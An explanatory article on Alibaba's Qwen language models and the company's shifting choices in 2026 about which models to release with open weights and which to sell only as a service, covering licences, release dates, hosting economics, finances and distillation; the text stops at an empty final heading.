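# What Alibaba's closing of its flagship Qwen models means for those who build on open-weight AI

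## What Alibaba withheld in April 2026, and what it has released since

Qwen is a family of artificial intelligence models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Most are large language models, programs that take in text and write a reply. Many versions also accept images, sound or video. Alibaba opened a trial version, called Tongyi Qianwen, in April 2023, and that August it put the first model's files online for anyone to download. By April 2026, Qwen had more downloads and adaptations than any other family of downloadable models. By that August, Alibaba counted more than 460 Qwen models on public sites, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

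In April 2026 Alibaba released a new generation of models, Qwen3.6. It published the files of two fairly small models but kept the two strongest, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, on its own computers and offered them only as online services. Some writers mistakenly reported this as the first time Alibaba had closed a Qwen flagship (the most capable general model a developer offers at a given time), though something did change in April. Alibaba later published a flagship in August and withheld the next one in November.

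### Weights, licences and derivatives

A language model processes text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. It picks each next token by running all the text so far through a long calculation, using numbers it learned in training. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and developers give a model's size as the number of parameters it has, so 27B means 27 billion and 2.4T means 2.4 trillion. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can alter the model and run it on their own machines without asking the developer.

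An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, or from ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart, which Alibaba runs. The owner of a closed model keeps the files, and other people use the model through a chat application or an API, a paid online connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model on the owner's computers. The owner can raise the price, replace the model with a newer one or switch it off. Alibaba cannot do any of these things to a model that someone has already downloaded. In April it withheld the successors to its open Qwen models but left the older ones available, so people who already used Qwen kept access to the models they had.

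Alibaba's downloadable models are more accurately called "open-weight" than "open source", the term Alibaba and much of the press use. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which a programmer can rebuild it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data and training code, which Alibaba does not usually publish. When it released QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, in November 2024, it published the weights under an open-source licence but withheld the dataset and the training method. Most open Qwen models carry Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the model without payment.

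Much of Qwen's reach comes from the right to change the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own data to fit it to a particular task or language, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. A published model adapted this way is called a derivative. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, announced in November 2025 that it would build its Southeast Asian language model, Sea-Lion, on Qwen instead of Meta's Llama. Distillation is a related technique that trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The two techniques are often combined. In June 2026, for example, hobbyists released "Qwable", a Qwen model fine-tuned with data from Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic.

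Large Qwen models use a design called mixture-of-experts, and their names include the total and active parameter counts. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. According to the model card, the technical description that Alibaba's Qwen team published with the files, the model has 92 layers, each containing 512 "experts", or separate blocks of weights. For each token, a routing step selects ten experts, and an eleventh, shared expert always runs. Each token uses about 4 per cent of the model, so processing it takes about as much computation as it would in a much smaller model.

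The design saves far less on memory, because any of the experts may be needed for the next token, so the whole model has to stay quickly accessible. At two bytes per weight, a common format, 2.4 trillion parameters fill about 4.8 terabytes. Quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer digits, can cut this to a quarter, but 1.2 terabytes still requires a rack of specialised servers. The same method shrinks a 27B model from 54 gigabytes to about 14, which a good home computer can handle. Open models therefore differ widely in the hardware they need, from a single graphics card to a data centre.

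### The releases in order

The table lists the relevant general-purpose models, plus one large coding model and one multimodal model. Alibaba names its online services by tier (Max, Plus, Flash) and its weight files by size, so the same model may have two names. Alibaba Cloud sells Qwen3.6-35B-A3B through its API as "qwen3.6-flash", for example. A dash marks a closed model with no public parameter count.

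| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | – | Closed |
| 28 April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B, 22B active | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | 480B, 35B active | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | over 1T | Closed |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B, 17B active | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B | 27B to 122B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
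| 2 March 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B | 0.8B to 9B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 30 March 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni | – | Closed |
| 2 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | – | Closed |
| 16 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B, 3B active | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 20 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | – | Closed |
| 22 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | – | Closed |
| June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Plus | – | Closed |
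| 3 August 2026 (API), 12 August (weights) | Qwen3.8-Max, as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4T, 95B active | Open, Alibaba's own licence |
| 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 26 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125B | Open, Alibaba's own licence |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4T, 71B active | Closed |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35B, 3.8B active | Open, Apache 2.0 |

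Published accounts differ by a few days on some of these releases. *Qwen3.6*, by noze, gives 17 April for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while Qwen's own list on GitHub gives 16 April. The table follows Qwen's list, and time zones may explain the difference. The dates for Qwen3.8 are confusing because the model came out in three stages. Alibaba previewed it in July. It opened the paid service on 3 August and planned to release the weights the following week, as Quartz (2026) reported. Qwen's list dates the release of the weights to 12 August.

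### What was new in April

Alibaba had shipped flagship Qwen models with closed weights before Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. It did so with Qwen2.5-Max fifteen months earlier and with Qwen3-Max seven months earlier. In September 2024, it kept its most advanced models closed while releasing more than a hundred others. In its notes on the August 2026 release, Qwen describes Qwen3.8 as the first generation with a downloadable Max-class model, so every earlier Max model must have been closed. Doolpa's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026), a news item, mistakenly presents that model as the first flagship in the series to ship with closed weights only.

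This mistake is easy to make, and it recurred in November in a different form. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships", although Alibaba had released the weights of only one earlier Max. The mistake is easy partly because the newest and best-known Qwen was an open model for months at a time. Alibaba launched Qwen3 in April 2025 with a 235B model that anyone could download, and Qwen3-Max did not arrive until September. It launched Qwen3.5 the same way in February 2026, with a 397B model on the first day. Anyone who followed Qwen through Hugging Face and ignored Alibaba's cloud business could reasonably have thought that Alibaba always released the weights of its top model.

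The change in April more plausibly concerns this large open tier. The 397B model succeeded the 235B one, but it had no open successor in the next two generations. Qwen's GitHub list contains only two open models numbered 3.6, the larger of them 35B, and none numbered 3.7. The largest open Qwen model therefore shrank by a factor of eleven from one generation to the next. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the Qwen3.7-Max launch as a continuation of "Alibaba's shift from open to closed models". That description fits the tier just below Max, but it is wrong about Max itself, which was never open.

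This reading is complicated by the absence of new small models as well as large ones. Qwen3.5 came in eight open sizes, from 0.8B to 397B, but Qwen3.6 came in only two, with no new 4B, 9B or 122B model. Alibaba can hardly have been guarding a 4B model as a commercial secret. Qwen described 3.6 as a release that "prioritizes stability and real-world utility", which sounds like a partial refresh. Perhaps the team remade only the sizes it thought most useful. That could well explain the missing small models, and most likely nobody made a 4B version. It does much less to explain the missing large one, because Alibaba did train stronger 3.6 models and was selling access to them in the same weeks.

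Users of the largest open Qwen waited less time for a successor in 2026 than they had the year before. The 397B model came out 294 days after the 235B model, and Alibaba published Qwen3.8's weights 177 days after that. But the earlier wait was easier to bear because Alibaba released other large open models in the meantime, including the 480B coding model and a 235B model that reads images and video. It also released only one closed model above the open tier during that period, Qwen3-Max. During the later wait, it went through two generations, 3.6 and 3.7, and sold the higher-tier models of both without publishing their weights. By June 2026, anyone running the best large Qwen they could download was two generations behind Alibaba's paying customers.

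Alibaba also changed the order of release. In February it released the largest open model first and the smaller ones over the next two weeks. On 2 April it opened the paid service first, then released the first downloadable model two weeks later. It followed the April order again in November.

Even so, the April downloads are not negligible. Qwen titled its post on the second of them "Flagship-Level Coding in a 27B Dense Model". A dense model uses all its weights for every token. In the month when it closed the upper tiers, Alibaba was thus advertising a small open model as good enough to replace a large one for programmers, though this is the company's own claim. The DeepLearning.AI article points to revenue as a motive for the closure, noting that Alibaba had also begun to charge for its coding tool, Qwen Code.

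Other Chinese developers were split between open and closed models that spring, so Alibaba was not joining a general retreat from open weights. Z.ai, until then known for open weights, kept its GLM-5-Turbo closed at about the same time, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had long kept its main models closed. But on 20 April, the same day Alibaba brought out Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 with open weights.

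### August: a flagship with its weights

In July, Moonshot released a much larger model, Kimi K3. Within days, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and promised to publish the weights. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* that the company had shown no test results to support its claim that the model was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, and that the weights were still weeks away. The test results and the weights both came out in August.

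By August, Alibaba had moved far from its spring position, releasing a model well above the one it had declined to release in May. That holds even with some allowance for the figures, which Qwen compiled itself and which are for the hosted version. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Qwen gives Qwen3.8-Max 86.6 points and the closed Qwen3.7-Max 74.5. On DeepSWE 1.1, a set of software engineering tasks, the scores are 56.6 and 21.6. The two models are level on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, so the gain was mostly in long practical tasks. Fable 5 stayed ahead on most of the coding tests in the same comparison.

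The downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B lacks some features of the paid Qwen3.8-Max. It takes only text and always writes out its reasoning before answering, while the paid model also reads images, can skip the reasoning step and comes with built-in tools. The paid model accepts a million tokens at once by default. The open one accepts about 262,000, which users can extend to a million. The licence also changed. In April, Qwen (2026) stated on GitHub that all its open-weight models were licensed under Apache 2.0, but the 2.4T model has Alibaba's own licence, which sets conditions for large commercial providers.

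Two days later Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, which does read images, under Apache 2.0. On 26 August it added the 125B Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, close in size to the 122B model that had received no successor in April. For about three months, Alibaba's open models again included large, medium and small sizes, though none below 27B.

### November and December: Qwen4

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and put it on general sale five days later. Developers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and Alibaba also offers the model in its own applications. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, but a redesigned structure. It uses 71 billion of them for each token, down from 95 billion, and has another 328 billion in a separate lookup table of short token patterns.

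The most detailed reading of Qwen's launch post is Park (2026), *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, published on a Korean forum for users of the AI software PyTorch. It compares Qwen4-Max with the model people can download, before the final training of each, by how many bits they need to predict a byte of text. Qwen4-Max predicts better, needing about 5 to 13 per cent fewer bits across four subject areas. On Work360, Alibaba's in-house test of office tasks, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Qwen4-Max came first against other companies' models on 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. So it is an improvement, most visibly in cost, and the best open Qwen is now one generation behind the best closed one. In June the large open models were two generations behind.

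Park found no mention of weights for the Max model in the launch post, and no Qwen4 files on Hugging Face on 17 November. Qwen promised to open smaller models of the same generation but gave no sizes or dates. The Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 also reported on launch day, in *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, that open releases of small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow one after another.

The first of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared on 4 December. Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face now has a Qwen4 heading and a copy of the model in FP8, a format that takes one byte per weight. The model accepts text, images and video and up to a million tokens. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (Faisal, 2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and the number of active parameters as 3.8 billion, slightly more than the name suggests, with another 20.5 billion in a lookup table like that of Qwen4-Max. After quantisation,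 the model fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026).

This looks much like April. Alibaba again sold the large model first and then released an open 35B model, 18 days later this time and 14 days later in April. The comparison with August is less encouraging for anyone waiting for the flagship's weights. Alibaba published Qwen3.8's weights nine days after the paid service opened, and had announced them weeks in advance. By 5 December, Qwen4-Max had been on general sale for 19 days, and Alibaba had neither published its weights nor promised to. The lack of a promise matters more than the delay, since Alibaba can publish the weights whenever it likes. In July, it promised Qwen3.8's weights before it had shown the model's test results.

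Faisal reports that the Qwen team has more open Qwen4 models on the way. Alibaba has not said how large they will be. "Medium-sized", the term in the Chinese report, could mean anything from a new 27B model to a successor to the 397B one.

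## The case that open flagships do not pay

The simplest explanation for this record is that Alibaba wants its best models to earn money. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* made that case about Chinese developers in general in April, the week after Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus. It was published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It argues that these developers gave their models away when the models were worse than the best American ones, because openness won them users and attention. The open releases of Hangzhou-based DeepSeek then attracted worldwide notice, and the others spent 2025 trying to match them. But the attention did not bring in the money they needed for chips, so in 2026 developers began to sell their best models and give away only smaller ones.

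This argument holds only if training is getting more expensive, Chinese developers have less capital than American ones, the state is not making up the difference, and publishing the weights reduces a developer's sales. ChinaTalk argues for the first three points and assumes the last.

### Costs, capital and the state

ChinaTalk measures the cost of keeping up in one-gigawatt clusters, computing sites that each draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. Small open models may help a company find customers abroad and in robotics, but they will not pay for clusters of that size. Alibaba (2026) reports capital spending of RMB67.7 billion (about $10 billion) in the June quarter of 2026, up 75 per cent in a year. The same equipment serves cloud customers, so the figure overstates what Qwen costs. A closer guide is the loss at AI Labs and Applications, the unit that holds the model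 laboratories, the Qwen consumer app and QwenWork, an AI agent for offices. By Alibaba's adjusted measure, the unit's operating loss was RMB13.9 billion in the quarter, up from RMB3.2 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributes the loss to spending on AI capabilities and the cost of running the app, and does not separate the two.

American AI developers attract far more capital than Chinese ones. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, helped Alibaba get started with $20 million. According to ChinaTalk, he has more recently invested nearly $100 billion in OpenAI and nothing in Chinese AI. Gulf investors have put about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu and about $15 billion, or 150 times as much, into Anthropic and OpenAI.

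These figures describe start-ups much better than they describe Alibaba, which held RMB474.5 billion ($69.9 billion) in cash and liquid investments at the end of June. In August it raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) by selling new shares, all of it meant for AI. It made another RMB50.5 billion of capital investments in the September quarter, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Alibaba spent about $17.5 billion in those two quarters alone, although ChinaTalk wrote that China's leading AI companies lack the funds to burn tens of billions of dollars as American labs do. Most of Alibaba's spending, however, went on assets it expects to pay for themselves within three years.

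So Alibaba can afford to give a flagship away, but its shareholders may not keep accepting it. Including capital spending, the company spent RMB79 billion more cash than it took in over the two quarters, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive, does not expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028. By the time of the November results, the shares had fallen about 43 per cent since the start of the year, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026).

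ChinaTalk contrasts the hundreds of billions that Beijing has invested in chip hardware with its very limited funding for the companies that train models, even though policy documents praise open source. This account looks sound, and Alibaba's recent fundraising is consistent with it, since the money came from banks and shareholders. But a lack of subsidy does not by itself explain why a company short of money would close its models, since it could publish the weights and also sell the service.

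### Who earns from open weights

A developer can earn from an open model by running it for customers through an API, renting computers to customers who run it themselves, or charging to install, adapt and support it. But anyone else can do the same. A rival host can download the weights and sell essentially the same model without having paid to train it. Customers can easily switch hosts, so hosts compete on price, which falls towards the cost of running the model and leaves little to pay for training the next one.

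As a made-up example, suppose a developer spends $500 million on a flagship and sells it for six months before a newer one replaces it. Any competent host can run the model for $1 per million tokens, and customers want 400 trillion tokens in that time. The developer charges $3 per million tokens if the model is closed, but if it is open, competition lowers the price to $1.20 and the developer keeps half the market.

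| Case | Price per million tokens | Developer's sales, trillion tokens | Earned above running cost | After the $500m cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | $3.00 | 400 | $800m | $300m profit |
| Open | $1.20 | 200 | $40m | $460m loss |
| Closed, chips scarce | $3.00 | 200 | $400m | $100m loss |
| Open, chips scarce | $2.50 | 200 | $300m | $200m loss |

At the open price, the developer would have to sell 2,500 trillion tokens to recover its costs, more than six times total market demand. If free weights doubled the market and the developer kept its half share, it would earn $80 million, still too little to recover its costs. This is the strongest argument for closing a flagship, and it holds even if the developer is rich.

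The last two rows of the table change only the assumption about chip supply. The developer can now serve only 200 trillion tokens, and its rivals are short of chips too, so they have little reason to cut prices and the open model sells for $2.50. Opening the weights then costs the developer $100 million instead of $760 million. Most of the customers who go to other hosts are ones it could not have served.

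Alibaba's position is closer to the case where chips are scarce. On its August results call, transcribed in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), management cited an industry consensus that AI computing capacity will remain in short supply until at least 2030. The shortage may get worse for Alibaba. After the United States published new chip export rules on 16 November, Wu said the company might cut its long-term target for computing capacity.

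Alibaba's cloud also runs a rival's model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, for paying customers, on the same in-house chips that serve Qwen3.8-Max. An Alibaba executive was asked in August whether the spread of open models would hurt profits. The executive answered that gross margins on Alibaba's own models and on other companies' were "very comparable", and that a flourishing supply of open models was good for a cloud provider. This is a real objection to ChinaTalk's argument as applied to Alibaba, because the company can earn money from a model no matter who trained it.

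But gross margin leaves out the cost of training. If hosting Moonshot's model earns as much per yuan of sales as hosting Qwen, Alibaba's laboratories add nothing to the margin, and a cloud company interested only in hosting would train no models. The executive gave other reasons for training them, chiefly the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Alibaba's own models do still bring in most of the revenue on its model platform, though.

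### Alibaba's reorganisation in March

The closures followed a month of upheaval. On 4 March 2026, Junyang Lin, Qwen's lead researcher, announced his resignation on X. He had been central to releasing Qwen's weights since 2024. The blogger Willison (2026) gathered the first reports in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*. The researchers in charge of Qwen's coding models and of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, also announced they were leaving, and many younger colleagues resigned the same day. Wu addressed an emergency staff meeting that afternoon. Members of the team told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that they had worked with far fewer resources than their competitors.

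Willison's account suggests that the resignations had a more ordinary cause than a defeat for supporters of open models. He understood that Lin left after a reorganisation put a researcher hired from Google in charge of Qwen, though he had not confirmed this. The complaint about resources fits ChinaTalk's picture of a company under strain, but nothing in these reports connects the resignations to a dispute over weights. The team also published a far larger model in August without Lin.

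The creation of Alibaba Token Hub that same month is better evidence of a commercial motive. In a May article on its annual results, Alibaba (2026) wrote that it had set up this business group, under Wu, to sharpen its focus on "Model-as-a-Service", the sale of access to models. VectorShift's *2026 Q3 summary*, an automated digest of an Alibaba results call, lists the Tongyi laboratory, the model service business and Qwen among the merged units. The people who train the models therefore now report to the same executive as those who sell them. 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, describes the new group as a turn towards selling tokens, after Alibaba had spent heavily at the start of the year to win users for the Qwen app. Alibaba also began charging for Qwen Code that spring, which fits the same turn.

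The timing suggests a revenue motive. Alibaba created Token Hub in March and released the closed Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus within weeks. It gave a different reason for closing Omni, whose predecessor had been open. Its cloud division pointed to Hugging Face download figures and said that the Omni models were less popular with developers, as Hwang reported for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, citing the *South China Morning Post*. That may be true, but it cannot explain why Alibaba closed a flagship. A simple revenue motive is harder to reconcile with the company's decision in August to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under the same chief executive and sales target.

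### What the accounts show about model revenue

Alibaba publishes two AI revenue figures that are easy to confuse. The broader one, AI-related product revenue, covers rented computing for AI as well as models and applications. The narrower one covers model and application services, including Model Studio (Bailian in China), a platform where customers pay to use Qwen and other models. Alibaba reports the narrower figure as annualised recurring revenue, which is the current rate of repeat sales scaled up to a year.

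Alibaba's model services were growing very fast, but they may only have been keeping pace with the rest of its AI business. In May, management put annualised revenue from Bailian, its model platform, at more than RMB8 billion, according to Barchart's *Alibaba Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. That was roughly 22 per cent of the figure for all AI products, about RMB36 billion. By August, annualised revenue from model and application services had passed RMB16 billion. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reported AI revenue of RMB17.9 billion for the September quarter, or about RMB72 billion a year, so the share was again about 22 per cent. Measured against the June quarter's annualised AI revenue of RMB49.5 billion, the share would be 32 per cent, but that compares a newer figure with an older one.

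In May Alibaba Cloud published Wu's forecast of RMB30 billion in annualised model and application revenue by the end of 2026, along with his remark on its "high-margin profile". The company expects model services to become its largest cloud product within five years. In August management said it was still confident of reaching the RMB30 billion. Wu's prepared remarks in November, transcribed in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), contain no new figure for model services. They include only the broad figure, which was 49 per cent of the cloud's recurring revenue from outside customers. The 35 per cent reported in August was a share of all outside revenue, so part of the rise comes from the change of base.

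The costs are easier to see. In the June quarter, cloud computing and chips earned RMB5.6 billion while AI Labs and Applications lost RMB13.9 billion, a combined loss of RMB8.2 billion. In the September quarter, the cloud unit earned RMB8.8 billion and AI Labs and Applications lost RMB10.5 billion, reducing the combined loss to RMB1.7 billion. The cloud profit includes ordinary storage and computing unrelated to Qwen. Even so, Alibaba is now fairly close to covering the losses of its AI labs and apps with its cloud profit, and it got closer in the quarter when it opened a flagship. The improvement may not have come from sales, because management had said in August that it expected more efficient spending on model training and on marketing the Qwen app to narrow the losses at AI Labs and Applications.

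### The developers that stayed open

Richer developers were mostly the first to close, though ChinaTalk's argument implies that those with the least money should have been. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no cloud business like Alibaba's to fall back on, went on publishing the weights of their main models in 2026. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, and the search company Baidu sold their flagship models only as a service in spring 2026. Tencent's capital spending in the September quarter, RMB65.1 billion by 王's figures, was higher than Alibaba's.

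ChinaTalk foresaw some of this. It expected companies trailing China's leading developers to keep publishing open models, since an open model attracts more notice than "a closed one no-one wants to pay for", and distillation makes a second-rank model fairly cheap to build. On this version of the argument, a developer closes its model once the model is good enough to sell, whether or not the developer is short of money. That fits Tencent better than the plain version does, but it does not fit Alibaba's decision in August to give away a model much stronger than any it had closed in the spring.

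Zhipu, which operates overseas as Z.ai, is the best example for ChinaTalk's argument. It is a smaller company under financial pressure, and it kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. Hwang reports that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually moving to the company's API, and that Zhipu no longer needed open releases to become known overseas.

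Zhang had an obvious interest in telling investors this, and the report doesn't give the number of customers who moved or what they paid. His two remarks also support different conclusions. If customers chose to pay for the API when they could have had the model for free, the open weights did not lose Zhipu those sales and may have helped win them. Those sales are a reason to close the weights only if the customers would otherwise have gone to a cheaper host of the same model, which Zhang is not reported to have said. His remark about overseas recognition is a stronger argument for closing. Once enough people know a company's name, a free flagship brings in fewer new customers, while rival hosts can still take just as many.

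### Whether closing raised revenue

No published figures show that it did. Alibaba does not break down revenue by model or separate sales of closed models from open ones. It does publish total AI revenue by quarter, and those quarters happen to line up quite well with the changes in its release policy.

| Quarter of 2026 | Newest large Qwen | AI product revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Cloud growth on the year, outside customers |
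|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Open from 16 February (Qwen3.5) | RMB9.0bn | – | 40% |
| April to June | Closed (Qwen3.6, Qwen3.7) | RMB12.4bn | 38% | 45% |
| July to September | Open from 12 August (Qwen3.8) | RMB17.9bn | 45% | 64% |

Alibaba's AI revenue rose sharply while its large models were closed, and rose faster in the quarter when it opened one. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026) reports that the company attributes the later quarter's growth to wider use of AI products. The timing does not show that opening the model caused the faster growth. New in-house chips came into service in August, and when computing is scarce, revenue depends heavily on how many chips a company can switch on and what it can charge for them. Customers were also moving to AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots do.

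The same caution applies to Alibaba's model platform, Model Studio, whose revenue rate doubled between May and August. The platform already had eight times as many customers in the March quarter as a year earlier, and Alibaba's AI revenue has more than doubled year on year for thirteen quarters running, through open and closed flagships alike. So although most of the growth between May and August came before Alibaba published Qwen3.8's weights, closure may not have caused it. When the executive said margins were comparable, Alibaba had been selling closed flagships for more than four months. If they commanded a large premium over other companies' models, the margins should have differed.

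Closing the flagships might earn Alibaba money that does not show up in API sales. In August an executive said that, in his personal view, selling models through an API was only a "transitional approach" and the eventual business would be finished products and results. He added that opinions differed inside the company. *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高* (陈, 2026) reports that Wu told investors in November that customers can easily replace one application with another if many run on the same underlying model, and that he doubted an app could keep its users without a stronger model of its own. Qwen4-Max had gone on general sale without weights three days earlier. If that is the reasoning, the return on a closed flagship should appear in products such as the Qwen app and QwenWork. Revenue at AI Labs and Applications, the unit that includes them, rose 51 per cent on the year to RMB4.4 billion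 in the September quarter, but that was still well under half of the unit's loss.

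## The case that Alibaba is choosing what to open

In August, Alibaba published the weights of a model it could have remained the only one to sell, which is hard to explain if open flagships do not pay. Another reading is that Alibaba has followed one policy throughout, opening the models that are worth more to it open and selling the others. When it closed Qwen3.6-Plus in April, it promised to keep opening models in "developer-friendly sizes", and it published the first of them two weeks later. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that the company made a similar promise when it launched Qwen4-Max. Alibaba began to keep that promise in December.

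Catherine Thorbecke, who writes about Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, argued early for this reading in an April 2026 column carried by the Taipei Times. She accepts much of the funding argument, but thinks that giving up openness altogether could hurt Chinese developers more than keeping it would. Open weights let them build on one another's work and have won them users abroad. Cursor, an American coding start-up valued at $29.3 billion, built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thorbecke also cites a former employee of GitHub, the code-sharing site, who sees openness as one reason China produces about half of the world's AI researchers. She therefore expected a mix of open and closed releases, and said DeepSeek's next model would be the real test. DeepSeek has continued to publish its main models.

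Most of these benefits go to Chinese AI as a whole, however, and Alibaba would share in them even if only DeepSeek and Moonshot published their weights. Thorbecke's argument therefore explains why China will keep producing open models better than it explains why Alibaba should pay for some of them. She also wrongly describes April as a break with an open approach. Alibaba had been mixing open and closed models for a year and a half when she wrote, and by overlooking this she misses some of the best evidence for her prediction.

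### What Alibaba gains from small open models

In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Brand, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, argued that the small Qwen models get developers used to working with Alibaba, which is a huge opportunity for its cloud business. He said Alibaba was "succeeding wildly" at this. He thought the large Qwen models compared less well with their rivals, and suggested that Alibaba finds it harder to focus on them because it is a cloud company with so many other opportunities.

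Alibaba has made it easy for a programmer who builds a product on a downloaded 27B model to switch to its paid service later, whether to get a stronger model or to stop looking after servers. On the download page for the largest Qwen3.8 model, Qwen recommends the service to anyone who would rather not run the model themselves. The sample code there works with either a private server or Alibaba's cloud. To move from the first to the second, the programmer changes the address, the access key, the model name and the format of one setting.

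Lambert gave no figures for how many developers end up paying Alibaba, and many may not. The 27B model has an Apache 2.0 licence, so a start-up can run it on Amazon's cloud as easily as on Alibaba's. A developer has to come to Alibaba only for something nobody else sells, such as a closed flagship. Lambert's argument therefore gives Alibaba a good reason to open its small models and a reason to keep the largest one closed. It explains what happened in April and November better than what happened in August.

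### How a closed flagship improves the open models

A developer that has trained a large model can use it to make small ones cheaply. Qwen's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team did this for six models, from 0.6B to 30B parameters. The team first put two larger models, of 32B and 235B, through four stages of post-training, then used them to help train the six smaller ones.

The small model first learned to reproduce answers that the teachers had written to a large set of prompts. It then wrote its own answers, and at each token the team compared the probabilities it gave to all the possible next tokens with the teacher's. Training adjusted the small model's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities.

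The second phase trains a small model quickly because it gives feedback on every token. Suppose the small model has written "17 × 3 =" and gives "41" a probability of 0.5 and "51" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives "51" a probability of 0.98. The difference immediately shows where the small model went wrong and by how much. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the model would usually finish the whole answer before getting a single score.

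The Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with the second phase of distillation on its 8B model, starting both from the end of the first phase. At that point the model scored 55.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 GPU-hours, or about two years on one processor. The second phase of distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the computing time used to train the teacher, but Alibaba has already done that training if it is selling the large model anyway.

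Alibaba can close a flagship and still pass on much of its ability in a small open model, because outsiders do not need the teacher's weights for this to work. In 2025 both teachers were open, so anyone with enough computing power could have repeated the procedure. With a closed teacher, outsiders can normally buy only its written answers, which are enough for the first phase but not for the second.

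It is less clear whether Alibaba made Qwen3.8-27B this way. On GitHub, Qwen cites only a blog post for Qwen3.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes a reward system that graded the model's work by running its code, judging text and images against written criteria, and sending agents to inspect the results. This is reinforcement learning, and it doesn't show whether Alibaba also used the 2.4T model to train the 27B one. Alibaba probably did, given the team's earlier results, but that is a guess.

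The first open Qwen4 model at least shows that closing the large model has not made the small ones worse. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B beat the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 6 of 12 published tests and Qwen3.8-27B on 10. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 25 points on its general index, five more than Qwen3.8-27B. Using Qwen4-Max to train it could explain the gain, but so could the new design or better data. Some developers were still disappointed because they had hoped for a Qwen4-27B.

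### Kimi K3 and the promise of weights

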